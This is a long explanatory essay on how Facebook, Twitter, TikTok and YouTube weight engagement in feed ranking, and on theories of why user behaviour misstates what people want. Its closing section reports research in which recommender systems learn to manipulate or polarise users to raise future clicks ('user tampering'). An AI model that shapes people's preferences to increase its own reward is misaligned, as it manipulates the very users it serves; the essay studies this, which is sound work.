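Technology companies soon adopted the campaign's language. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that he wanted time on Facebook to be "time well spent". That year, Apple and Google introduced tools that showed people how long they used each app and let them set limits. The tools helped people leave an app but did not change how any feed ranked posts. The slogan gave no method for identifying well-spent time, so each company could choose its own.

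### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook used a metric called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, announced it in *Bringing People Closer Together*. He wrote that the feed would now predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends, and would favour posts from friends and family over those from publishers and businesses. Zuckerberg said research had shown that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with others. He also said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

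Internal documents showed a second reason. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reported that comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017. Original posts by ordinary users had been declining for years, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. Staff never established the cause of the declines, though they suspected that professional video was part of the problem.

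*Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes a May 2018 presentation in which one employee argued that ranking itself discouraged personal posts. The employee reasoned that a ranked feed hides the posts of dull acquaintances, so people have little reason not to add another "friend". They then collect friends they barely care about and, as a result, share less of their lives with them. Other employees disagreed.

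The public and private reasons for MSI were compatible. An employee said in a training video that people "will probably leave the app if it's bad for them". Staff from other platforms also had commercial reasons to value conversation. Participants at the workshop organised by Cunningham and colleagues reported that reactions requiring more effort, such as longer comments, tended to deserve larger weights if the goal was retention.

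Facebook built the first version of its weighted formula in just over a month. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a 2021 CNN report by Metz, describes how staff chose the weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction, and many put little value on having their posts reshared. Staff also examined experiments in which some people's posts got extra likes or comments, and estimated how many more posts people would write as a result. The weights therefore partly reflected what made people post more, which may differ from what they found meaningful.

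At launch, a like was worth 1 point. A reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare without added text was worth 5. A "significant" comment, message or reshare, which needed only a few words to qualify, was worth 30. The company could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

Arvind Narayanan, in his guide for the Knight First Amendment Institute, concludes that engineers added the closeness multiplier to favour friends and family, even where this reduced engagement in the short term. He reasons that if the aim were only to predict reactions, the multiplier would be unnecessary, because a good model would learn which users respond more to friends than to brands.

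### A family photo and a political post

Two invented posts show what these weights reward. The 15 points for a short comment come from *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a *Washington Post* investigation. It reports that until late 2020 even a comment containing only a full stop earned 15 points.

| | Family photo | Political post |
|---|---|---|
| Likes (1 point each) | 100 × 1 = 100 | 20 × 1 = 20 |
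| Angry reactions (5 points each) | 0 | 20 × 5 = 100 |
| Short comments (15 points each) | 4 × 15 = 60 | 0 |
| Long comments (30 points each) | 0 | 10 × 30 = 300 |
| **Total** | **160** | **420** |
| Total if anger counts for nothing | 160 | 320 |

Twice as many people reacted to the photo as to the political post, but the political post's score is more than twice as high. Most of that score comes from ten long comments, which may be an argument. With angry reactions weighted at zero and short comments still worth half as much as long ones, the photo would score higher only if a long comment were worth less than 10 points.

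The multiplier for closeness can also reverse the order. If all the political post's reactions had come from strangers, its original 420 points would fall to 126 and it would rank below the photo. If they had come from members of the same group, it would have 210 points and still rank above the photo.

The table counts past reactions, as Facebook did when it measured the success of a change. To rank a feed, the system applied such weights to the predicted probabilities of reactions. If 1,000 people had seen each post and future viewers responded at the same rates, the posts would score 0.16 and 0.42 points per showing. The table also combines weights from different years. Facebook had already cut the weight of every reaction emoji to 1.5 before it set the weight of anger to zero, so removing anger would by itself have lowered the political post's score only from 350 to 320.

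### Comments, reshares and political parties

By the company's main measures, MSI worked at first. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests from August 2018 it slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day, while time on the platform fell. A November 2019 research note quoted by Metz also found gains in interactions and daily users, but it found that people spent more time looking at the News Feed. The two findings on time may reflect different measures, since people also use Facebook outside the feed.

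In India, MSI reduced the number of people using Facebook on Android phones each day, and by September 2018 the company was giving recommended video a larger role in eleven countries. In early 2019, the ranking team concluded that MSI no longer increased visits.

Users and publishers had complained much sooner. Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many felt that their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, told Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive material was now its most successful. He cited a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had a reason to complain, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 per cent in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed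 got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites.

Political parties made a similar complaint. In April 2019 Facebook researchers reported that the social media team of one Polish party estimated the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These claims come from politicians, who have an incentive to blame the algorithm rather than themselves, and there was no comparison group of parties without MSI. A separate analysis found 43 per cent more insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence. The parties' accounts are still useful evidence of what campaigners believed the feed rewarded, and those beliefs could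 affect what they posted.

Data scientists at Facebook traced much of the trouble to reshares, where they found that misinformation and violent material were unusually common. One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", raised a post in a person's feed if people further along the chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. Removing this part for political and health posts reduced false content in early tests, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

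Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change to other subjects. She reported that Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The company had introduced MSI to measure what was good for people, and its chief executive was now using it as a reason to reject a proposal to reduce harm.

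Facebook also cut the weight on reshares to 1.5 in 2020 but kept a high weight on comments. Narayanan suspects that this increased the relative advantage of posts that start arguments, but acknowledges that no available evidence can confirm this. By 2021 Facebook had stopped using predicted comments and shares to raise political posts, according to an internal statement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues.

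### From five points for anger to none

Facebook introduced reaction emojis in 2016 and began counting each as five likes in 2017. Staff reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step and so showed a stronger feeling. Merrill and Oremus also found that Facebook often gave new features high weights to encourage people to adopt them, with a multiplier of up to 600 for live video. These weights promoted the features regardless of what users thought of the posts.

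An angry reaction was especially hard to interpret. Zuckerberg once suggested in a public comment that people could use it to show they disliked something, but the system treated it as a signal to show more of the same.

In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, low-quality political news and anti-vaccine material. Employees proposed lowering the weight of angry reactions that year, but managers rejected the plan at the last minute because they did not want to value some emotions above others. Some staff also pointed out that anger is a normal emotion and that protest movements against corrupt governments may depend on it. But giving every emotion five points was also a judgement, and it was not neutral once the company knew that angry reactions were more common on such material.

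Facebook reduced all reactions from five points to four in 2018 and to 1.5 in 2020. In September 2020 it set anger to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2. Staff had considered 0.5 for anger. According to a July 2020 planning document quoted by Metz, they consulted the communications department on which of the two values would be "more externally defendable".

The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, defended the original weights, arguing that a rarer emoji is a stronger sign of interest than an ordinary like and that people chose "love" far more often than "angry". Facebook's figures support the second point. In a typical week in 2020, users clicked "like" 63 billion times, "love" 11 billion times and "angry" 429 million times. At five points per emoji, anger would have supplied about 2 per cent of the points from these three reactions. But angry reactions can still determine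 how highly a post ranks when they are concentrated on it.

After the company set the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before. The company could have made this change earlier without measurably reducing engagement.

Facebook's other safeguard was to lower the scores of harmful posts, usually by half. It had a simpler flaw, which a data scientist discovered in 2019: scores had no upper limit. A typical post scored a few hundred points, but a few posts reached a billion, and halving such a score still left the post at the top of the feed.

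### Haugen's disclosures and the company's reply

The public learned most of this from Frances Haugen, a former product manager on Facebook's civic integrity team. She gave thousands of internal documents to American regulators and to Congress, and the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on them in September 2021. Haugen testified to the Senate on 5 October and told the British Parliament later that month that "Anger and hate is the easiest way to grow on Facebook".

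Zuckerberg replied in a public note on the day of the Senate hearing. He called it "deeply illogical" to claim that Facebook pushes angry content for profit, arguing that advertisers don't want their ads beside it. He also wrote that Facebook had introduced MSI knowing that people would spend less time on the site, and that a company that put profit first would not have done so.

Lars Backstrom, Facebook's vice-president in charge of ranking, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to deal with this. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that many of them were older than Facebook. A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", because the feed had already counted likes, comments and shares.

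Zuckerberg's reply is strongest against the charge that Facebook set out to make people angry. The published documents don't show that, and the angry reaction had the same weight as the love reaction until 2020. The charge in most of the memos is instead that the formula rewarded comments and reshares regardless of what had provoked them, and that managers rejected some remedies to protect engagement. Zuckerberg's point about lost time does little to answer this, because the company accepted that loss in the hope of more comments and posts, whose decline it considered a threat to the business. However, Haugen selected the documents, and many of them record the views of individual employees rather than settled findings.

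### Twitter's ten weights

Facebook never published its weights, but Twitter did in 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. In its explanation of the release, Twitter said that it trained its ranking model to maximise "positive engagement" and that the model predicts ten outcomes for each post, including likes, retweets and replies. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the weights.

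| Predicted outcome | Weight |
|---|---|
| The author engages with the viewer's reply | 75 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| "Good" click on the author's profile | 12 |
| "Good" click on the post (two versions) | 11 and 10 |
| Retweet | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Watching at least half of a video | 0.005 |
| Negative feedback, such as "not interested" | −74 |
| Report | −369 |

The large negative weights affect the score even when a reaction is unlikely. A one in 1,000 chance of a report subtracts 0.369, about as much as a 74 per cent chance of a like adds.

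In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Narayanan approved of the formula's heavy penalty for negative feedback, which let users improve their feeds by objecting to posts. He also approved that the formula did not appear to reward posts that people paused over, because he thought doing so would have favoured trashy material that people can't help staring at. The formula included one passive behaviour, watching half of a video, but gave it almost no weight.

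The formula had no term for accuracy, quality or users' survey answers. It also omitted a separate step in which Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Twitter kept the trained models private to protect users' data, so outsiders could see how much a reply counted but not which posts the system predicted would attract one. Twitter also revised the weights shortly after releasing them, which probably explains why *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, quotes an early reading in which a reply was worth 27 retweets, twice the later figure.

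Li and Gao argue that the problem with value models is that they add reactions together. Whatever the weights, enough expected likes can always make up for a lack of replies. They regard likes and retweets as quick reactions, and replies and quote tweets as thoughtful ones. In a collection of tweets from the 2024 American election, among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33 per cent of engagement with low-credibility sources and 46 per cent with high-credibility ones.

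They rebuilt the ranking system and simulated several alternatives. Changing the weights did little to reduce the relative exposure of low-credibility sources, and sometimes increased it. What did help was a "gate" that lowers a post's whole score unless the system expects enough replies and quotations:

score = (weighted sum) × 1 / (1 + e^(−(S − θ)/c))

Here *S* is the weighted sum for replies and quotations alone, θ is the threshold, and *c* sets how sharply the gate opens. When *S* equals θ, the post keeps half its score.

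Facebook's experience is a serious objection to this proposal. Its staff had also assumed that written comments signalled something worthwhile, and publishers learned to provoke them. The simulation could not show whether that would happen again, because it held the posts and the users' behaviour fixed.

### TikTok's leaked formula

In December 2021 the *New York Times* obtained an internal document explaining TikTok's recommendations to employees. Gizmodo reproduces its equation, which in ordinary notation is:

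score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

The *Times* did not define the symbols. *What Makes TikTok Tick* plausibly interprets P and E as predictions, and V as the value that TikTok places on each response. The values are missing, so the formula shows which four behaviours count but not how much viewing time a comment is worth.

The formula also has no negative terms, although TikTok lets people mark a video as "not interested". It omits whether people watch to the end, which Narayanan notes is a strong signal according to TikTok's public documentation. Playtime doesn't capture this, since someone who finishes a 15-second clip and abandons a one-minute clip halfway has watched the second for longer but completed only the first. The document described the equation as "highly simplified", so the real system may well include both kinds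 of signal.

According to Smith's *How TikTok reads your mind*, employees also read about four goals: "user value", "long-term user value", "creator value" and "platform value". *A survey on multi-objective recommender systems* (Jannach and Abdollahpouri, 2023) discusses both conflicts this list implies, between the short and the long term and between users, suppliers and the company. The equation doesn't show how TikTok resolves either conflict. Any allowance for creators or long-term user value would have to be included in the equation's four values or added somewhere else.

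### YouTube's mixture of engagement and satisfaction

YouTube described its approach in a 2019 paper by Zhe Zhao and colleagues at Google, about the system that suggests what to watch next. Their model predicted two groups of behaviour. Engagement included clicks and watch time, and satisfaction included likes and ratings. The system then combined the predictions by multiplication, with weights as exponents that engineers tuned by hand:

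score = p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × …

Multiplication penalises a video that does badly on either measure. Suppose one video has a 0.30 chance of a click and a 0.02 chance of a like, while another has chances of 0.15 and 0.10. With equal weights, the first video ranks higher when the chances are added (0.32 to 0.25), but the second ranks higher when they are multiplied (0.015 to 0.006).

The paper omitted the weights, so outsiders could not tell how much satisfaction counted against viewing time. *DSelect-k* (2021) also separates engagement from satisfaction, in a recommender with billions of users, but its satisfaction predictions are of behaviours such as likes and dislikes. Facebook and Twitter counted likes as engagement, so a company can claim to balance engagement with satisfaction just by reclassifying likes.

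YouTube has since tried to reduce the guesswork: *Learned Ranking Function* (2024) describes its system for learning how to combine the predictions to maximise long-term satisfaction. Meta, Pinterest and the Chinese video service Kuaishou were still using hand-built formulas.

### Asking people directly

YouTube's surveys came closer to what people usually mean by satisfaction. The company asked some viewers to give one to five stars to a video they had watched. Cristos Goodrow explained in 2021 that YouTube counted the viewing as "valued watch time" only if the video got four or five stars. YouTube chose whom to survey, whereas its old public star ratings had relied on enthusiasts to volunteer.

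Most people never answer surveys, so YouTube trained a model to predict what each viewer would have said. Facebook similarly predicted whether users would say a post was "worth your time", a phrase close to Harris's slogan. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop already used surveys about individual items in this way.

A random survey can reach people who never like or comment, and publishers can't easily manipulate it. It can also show why someone reacted to a post. For example, someone who likes a photograph of a singer at an awards ceremony may admire the singer, the ceremony or the dress.

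The most common objection to surveys is that too few people respond. Even if a survey is shown to a random sample of users, those who answer are not a random sample, since people in a hurry will ignore it and annoyed people may be especially keen to reply. Sparse answers also lead to weak predictions. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation.

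Weak predictions can still be useful when a system has many items to choose from. If both predictions and answers follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates will have a prediction about 3.2 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.2, its expected answer is about 0.65 standard deviations above average. But workshop participants found that the same model could work well for cats and badly for politics, so an overall correlation may hide failures on the subjects that cause the most concern.

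Another objection to surveys is that people flatter themselves in their answers, even when nobody else will see them. Carlos Gomez-Uribe of Netflix had made a similar complaint about star ratings. Asking about one video just after it ends reduces this problem, compared with asking what somebody generally likes, but doesn't remove it. In 2018 Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them. Those people may sincerely regret what they clicked on, or they may be giving the respectable answer. Survey answers alone don't show which, so a company that trusts them completely could build a feed that people say they like but don't use.

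Narayanan recounts that in early 2021 Facebook asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained a model to predict their answers. Posts with the widest reach were more likely to be "bad for the world". When Facebook used the model to rank such posts lower, people saw less of the objectionable material but opened the app less often. Facebook instead introduced a weaker version, which used the survey answers in ranking but limited their effect to avoid losing visits.

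## 2016–2026: theories of why behaviour misstates what users want

Facebook weakened its "good for the world" ranking because it led people to open the app less often. A critic would say the company put visits ahead of its users' considered judgement, while a defender of engagement would say users stayed away from a feed that somebody else thought was good for them. They disagree about how much people's behaviour reveals about what they want. After 2016, researchers developed several formal theories of the gap between what people do and what they want.

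### The case for trusting people's choices

The defence of engagement relies on revealed preference, an idea that the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. Tech Policy Press' *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions* criticises this reasoning, which it describes in the case of YouTube as the belief that people watch for as long as they want to and that what they want is what is best for them. The business analyst Ben Thompson wrote that Facebook knows better than anyone how much more users' actions reveal than their words. Krycho's *Revealed and Stated Preferences* quotes Thompson and disagrees with him.

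Defenders of optimising for engagement point out that nobody has to open an app and that users can easily switch to a rival. They also argue that what people watch is better evidence of what they want than what they say in surveys, because watching takes up their time, while giving a respectable survey answer requires them to give up nothing. They add that an engineer who demotes what millions of people choose to watch is claiming to know those people's interests better than they do.

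Cunningham (2023) reports in *Ranking by Engagement* that platform engineers often called attempts to measure quality paternalistic. Some of his other observations support that view. Companies that surveyed users were often disappointed to learn that people felt fairly positive about material the company considered sensitive, such as bad language or fierce partisan politics. Companies also tried several wordings of a survey question and chose between them by comparing the answers with their own measures of quality and sensitivity. Cunningham says this is how they arrived at awkward questions such as whether a post is "good for the world". If so, Facebook's survey partly measured whether users agreed with the company's own judgments.

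Field evidence for the defence comes from online shopping. Robert Donnelly and colleagues, in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, used a large randomised experiment in which an online retailer replaced a bestseller list with personalised rankings. Customers searched and bought more. The researchers then fitted a model of how people search to work out what the algorithm was maximising and what customers gained. The algorithm gave some weight to profit, but personalisation still substantially raised consumer surplus, the gap between the most that customers would have paid and what they paid. The researchers suggest that a retailer may do best by serving customers well, because it wants to keep them.

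The defence is easier to make for a shop, since customers spend money and usually know roughly what they are buying. The result also shows only that personalised ranking beat a bestseller list. Sellers could reduce the gain by raising their prices once the ranking sends them keener customers.

On social media, where most people pay nothing, the nearest equivalent is retention. Cunningham reports that people with engagement-ranked feeds typically use a service on 1 to 9 per cent more days in the long run than people with chronological feeds, and spend at least 10 per cent more time on it. Jonathan Stray, who helped write the report on the platforms' workshop, said in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that engagement ranking is good for retention and "not universally bad for users either".

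People may keep using a service that they would rather nobody had. In 2023, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok for four weeks. The students wanted $59 on average if their fellow students stayed on it, but would have paid $28 on average to have everyone, themselves included, leave. A student's choice to stay was sensible and free, but it didn't show that the student was better off because TikTok existed.

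### Choosing before knowing

People often have to choose before they know what they are getting. Cunningham compares ranking by engagement with selling apples by looks alone, which would fill shops with beautiful, bland apples. The problem is small for jokes and pictures, which people can judge at a glance, but large for factual claims.

He illustrates it with a simple model of headlines. Each headline has an apparent appeal *s*, and a reader who clicks gains *s* if the publisher is honest and nothing otherwise. Dishonest publishers copy whichever headlines draw the most clicks, until all the headlines they copy draw equally many. At that point, a headline with an appeal above some level κ is honest with probability κ/*s*. If κ is 4, a headline with an appeal of 5 is honest 80 per cent of the time and one with an appeal of 10 only 40 per cent, while headlines with an appeal below 4 are always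 honest.

Readers in this model distrust exciting headlines exactly as much as they should, but they still click on many false ones because an exciting headline may be true. Ranking by clicks can't distinguish the headline with an appeal of 5 from the one with an appeal of 10, since both get the same number of clicks. Removing the false headlines would make readers better off.

The companies' own tests fit this account. According to Cunningham, Facebook demoted exaggerated titles, copied material and links to pages full of advertisements, and in most cases its experiments confirmed that people then used the service more in the long run. It is hard to call these demotions paternalistic, because users' later behaviour supported the decision to overrule their clicks. Demoting sensitive material, however, often reduced retention, so a company that demotes it needs a different justification, such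 as harm to others or pressure from advertisers.

### "Behaviorism is not enough"

Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016), in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, objected to the habit of ignoring what people say when it conflicts with what they do. They accepted that behavioural data predict future behaviour well, but argued that the data can't show whether people are satisfied with what they did. They cited a 2014 talk by Neil Hunt of Netflix, who acknowledged that the company's main metric, people watching films, could not distinguish someone who valued the service from someone addicted to it.

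Ekstrand and Willemsen see two possible reasons why people say one thing and do another. People may not understand their own desires, in which case basing recommendations on their behaviour will work well. Or they may be unhappy with their behaviour and want to change it, in which case such recommendations will reinforce what they want to stop. For example, a system that has learned which crisps someone buys is of little help if that person is trying to eat better.

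They proposed asking people about their goals and building recommenders that support users' "better selves". One existing system ranked ways to save energy by difficulty, from switching off the lights to buying an efficient washing machine, and recommended steps that matched what the person could manage.

The paper is a short argument without an experiment, and it gives no test for telling the two possibilities apart. It also leaves out people who understand their own tastes and have nothing to regret, like the Netflix viewer who admires *Schindler's List* but wants a comedy on a Wednesday night.

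### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, modelled the second possibility mathematically. They compare a platform to a well-meaning host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host may refill it, thinking that the guest loves crisps, when the guest was hoping somebody would take the bowl away. The platform in their model likewise aims only to make users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay.

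The user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and sees one item after another. The model works as follows:

- Each item gives the reflective self an average benefit *v*, until that self has had enough. After each item there is a probability *q* that it still wants more.
- Each item also uses up time worth *W*, the value of whatever else the person could be doing.
- With probability *p*, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the person goes straight on to the next without deciding anything. Kleinberg and his co-authors call *p* the "moreishness" of the content.
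- If the item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self, the reflective self decides whether to leave.

A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. In the second, the person gets nothing from the items but stays until one fails to tempt the impulsive self, which takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. Adding the phases gives:

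expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and does so only if the expected net benefit is not negative.

Suppose *v* is 1.5 and *W* is 1. A platform starts from the first row of this table and tries three changes to its content.

| | *q* | *p* | Items wanted | Items watched | Net benefit |
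|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0.5 | 10 | 11 | 4.0 |
| Content that stays interesting for longer | 0.923 | 0.5 | 13 | 14 | 5.5 |
| More moreish content | 0.90 | 0.8 | 10 | 14 | 1.0 |
| Still more moreish content | 0.90 | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same session length, so an A/B test on viewing time would show no difference between the two changes, even though one made the person better off and the other took away three-quarters of the benefit. In the last row, a session would last 19 items and leave the person worse off than not watching, so they stop opening the app. The company would see engagement rise steadily until an enthusiastic user suddenly quit. Actual sessions are longest, at 15 items, when *p* is about 0.83, and at that point the person's net benefit is zero.

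Moreish content need not be bad, because tempting content may also be more enjoyable. If *v* rises with moreishness as 1.5 + 0.4*p* and *q* stays at 0.9, the net benefit grows from 5 at *p* = 0 to 6 at *p* = 0.5. It then falls, while sessions keep getting longer until *p* reaches about 0.9.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. The same objection applies to YouTube's preference for the longer bow tie video. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement is close to the best policy.

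The model is consistent with part of the revealed-preference defence. People who open the app expect to gain from it, so in this sense regular visits do show that a service is worth having. But they show only that the gain is not negative, so they can continue even when the gain shrinks. The person in the third row keeps coming back although the benefit has fallen to a quarter of its former level.

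The paper also suggests using surveys to diagnose content rather than to rank it by predicted answers. A platform could ask people after each session how satisfied they were, then check how satisfaction changes with session length. If it eventually falls, the content is probably too moreish. But this test can miss the problem. In the third row, satisfaction rises with length beyond about nine items, because people who have very long sessions have usually stayed interested. Comparing average satisfaction between the two versions of the content would reveal the loss.

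These results assume that items are statistically alike and independent of one another, that what a person watches today doesn't change what they enjoy tomorrow, and that users can accurately predict what a visit will be worth. The paper also defines a person's real interest as what their reflective self judges it to be, which defenders of engagement dispute. It has no data, so it can't show how moreish any real service is.

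In an experiment with about 2,000 American adults, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song paid some participants to use social media less and gave others a tool to limit their own future use. Many used the tool without being paid to, and it substantially reduced their social media use. The economists estimated in 2022 that self-control problems caused 31 per cent of social media use. This is some evidence for the idea of two selves, although the exact figure depends on their economic model. Participants were also partly unaware of their self-control problems, so real users may open an app that the users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, who predict their own behaviour accurately, would avoid.

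### Value as a measurement problem

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) treated value as a hidden variable, as psychologists treat intelligence or depression. The variable, *V*, is 1 if the user values an item and 0 if not. Clicks, replies and other behaviours are evidence about *V*, and the ideal ranking score is the probability that *V* is 1 given everything the user did.

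Behaviour alone can't reveal a hidden variable, so the method's designers chose an anchor, one action whose meaning they assumed. They worked with Twitter, where users could press "See less often", and assumed that nobody presses it on a tweet they value.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this helps. Suppose people press "See less often" on 2 per cent of the tweets they don't value and on none that they do. If they press it on 0.2 per cent of the tweets they replied to, then a tenth of those tweets were unwanted, and a reply indicates value with a probability of 0.9. If they press it on 1.4 per cent of the tweets they opened, then 70 per cent of those were unwanted, which would make opening a tweet a sign of dislike. But people often open a tweet to find out whether they want it. If they press the button on 4 per cent of the unwanted tweets they open, rather than 2 per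 cent, then only 35 per cent of opened tweets were unwanted, and opening becomes mild evidence of value, with a probability of 0.65.

The researchers ran into the same problem when they fitted their model to three days of data on Twitter's notifications. Their first realistic version put the probability of value after a click at 0.32, below the 0.5 they had assumed before seeing any behaviour. After they allowed for people clicking first and objecting afterwards, the estimate rose to 0.65. It was 0.77 for watching a video, 0.93 for a reply and 0.95 for staying more than 12 seconds. The model also captured combinations that a simple weighted sum would miss. Spending a long time in the app was strong evidence of value if the notification had brought the person there (0.91), but not if they were already using Twitter (0.64).

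Milli and colleagues refused to judge the result by engagement, since that would assume the answer. They turned to five kinds of evidence that psychologists use to check a test:

- whether the available behaviours are rich enough to capture value at all;
- whether people act for the reasons designers suppose (some users "favourited" a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation);
- whether the results fit together sensibly;
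- whether they agree with other measures, such as surveys;
- what happens when a company uses them.

They tested only whether the results fitted together.

The high score for replies shows how much the estimates depend on the anchor. Someone who replies angrily and doesn't think to press "See less often" counts as having valued the tweet. The estimates also assume that notifications sent at random were never valued, while those chosen by Twitter's algorithm were valued half the time. Behaviour that the existing algorithm was good at producing therefore tends to look like a sign of value. The researchers called this assumption a rough heuristic and warned about the bias.

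Behaviour can also misstate what users want when they act to influence the algorithm. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 recommender-system users, 32 of whom said they had deliberately interacted with posts, or avoided doing so, to influence what other people saw. A like from one of these users may be poor evidence of what that person wants to see. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

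### Temptation, return visits and regret

Later work has tried to estimate the two selves' preferences separately. In *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024), Sanzeed Anwar and colleagues gave each item two values, the lasting benefit it brings ("enrichment") and its immediate pull ("temptation"). In their model, people choose by the sum of the two, but the recommender should maximise enrichment alone.

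Suppose a documentary has an enrichment of 5 and a temptation of 1, and a celebrity clip has an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 7. The person chooses the item with the higher total, so they pick the clip (8) over the documentary (6) whenever both are on the list. If the recommender leaves the clip out, they watch the documentary unless another app offers something with a total above 6. Past choices reflect only these totals, so the researchers combined records of those choices with explicit feedback. Their recommender delivered more enrichment than conventional ones, but they showed this only in simulations, some of which used MovieLens ratings.

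Arpit Agarwal and colleagues proposed in 2024 to use the timing of return visits to distinguish items people value from items that merely gratify an impulse. They assumed that an item of the second kind brings people back soon or not at all, while a valuable one has a lasting effect on how often they return. They proved that visit data could separate the two effects under this assumption, and tested the method on synthetic data. But Allcott and his co-authors found that paying people to use social media less for a few weeks had effects that persisted after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly habit. A lasting rise in visits could therefore reflect habit rather than value.

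Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, define regret as what the user loses by following a recommendation. In much of the technical literature, regret instead measures what the system loses by choosing badly while it learns. Suppose a restaurant across town is worth 8 to someone, minus 5 for travel, and a nearby café is worth 5, minus 1 for travel. The restaurant leaves the person better off by 3 and the café by 4, so recommending the restaurant causes a regret of 1, even though the trip was worth making.

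They propose two rules for when a system should recommend nothing. Under the first, the system recommends an outing only if it is likely enough to be worth the journey, and under the second, only if the expected regret is small. This option is unusual, since most feeds always fill the screen.

Uğurel and Yabe describe regret as a comparison with what people would have found for themselves, but their equation compares the recommendation with the best option in the whole city, which few people would find. They tested the rules on simulated travellers because nobody can observe what a real person would have experienced on an outing they didn't take.

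### Systems that change their users

All these theories treat people's preferences as fixed and concern how to infer them from behaviour. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that a system built to maximise clicks can also "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". He added that people with extreme political views tend to be easier to predict, so a system could get more clicks by making users more extreme. This can happen without any engineer intending it, even if the software has no concept of politics.

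The argument depends on how far ahead the system optimises. Suppose someone clicks on balanced news half the time. They click on inflammatory stories 40 per cent of the time at first, but 70 per cent of the time after seeing three of them. Over ten showings, balanced news gets 5 clicks on average and inflammatory news gets 3 × 0.4 + 7 × 0.7, or 6.1. A system that maximises the next click will therefore keep showing balanced news, while one that maximises total clicks over ten showings has a reason to change the reader's habits by showing inflammatory stories.

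Most of the ranking models described so far predict the response to a single item, but this may not stop them from learning to influence later responses. In a 2020 experiment, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike gave simple learning programs a choice between a larger reward now and a smaller one that would improve the next reward. A program trained only on immediate reward should always take the larger one. But when the researchers trained several programs side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst with copies of the best, some learned to sacrifice immediate reward, because this selection favoured programs that improved their own future rewards.

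In a simulated recommender, the same procedure made predictions more accurate and changed users' interests more. Companies do something similar when they run A/B tests and keep whichever version has the best long-term figures. Krueger and his co-authors found that regularly moving each program to a different group of users reduced the problem, because a program no longer benefited from the changes it had caused.

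In 2021, Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh simulated a political news recommender that used reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time. It consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations and then show them stories that suited their new views. Evans and Kasirzadeh called this behaviour "user tampering". They had built the simulated users so that certain stories would polarise them, so the experiment shows that a standard algorithm will find and exploit such a weakness, but not that real readers have it.

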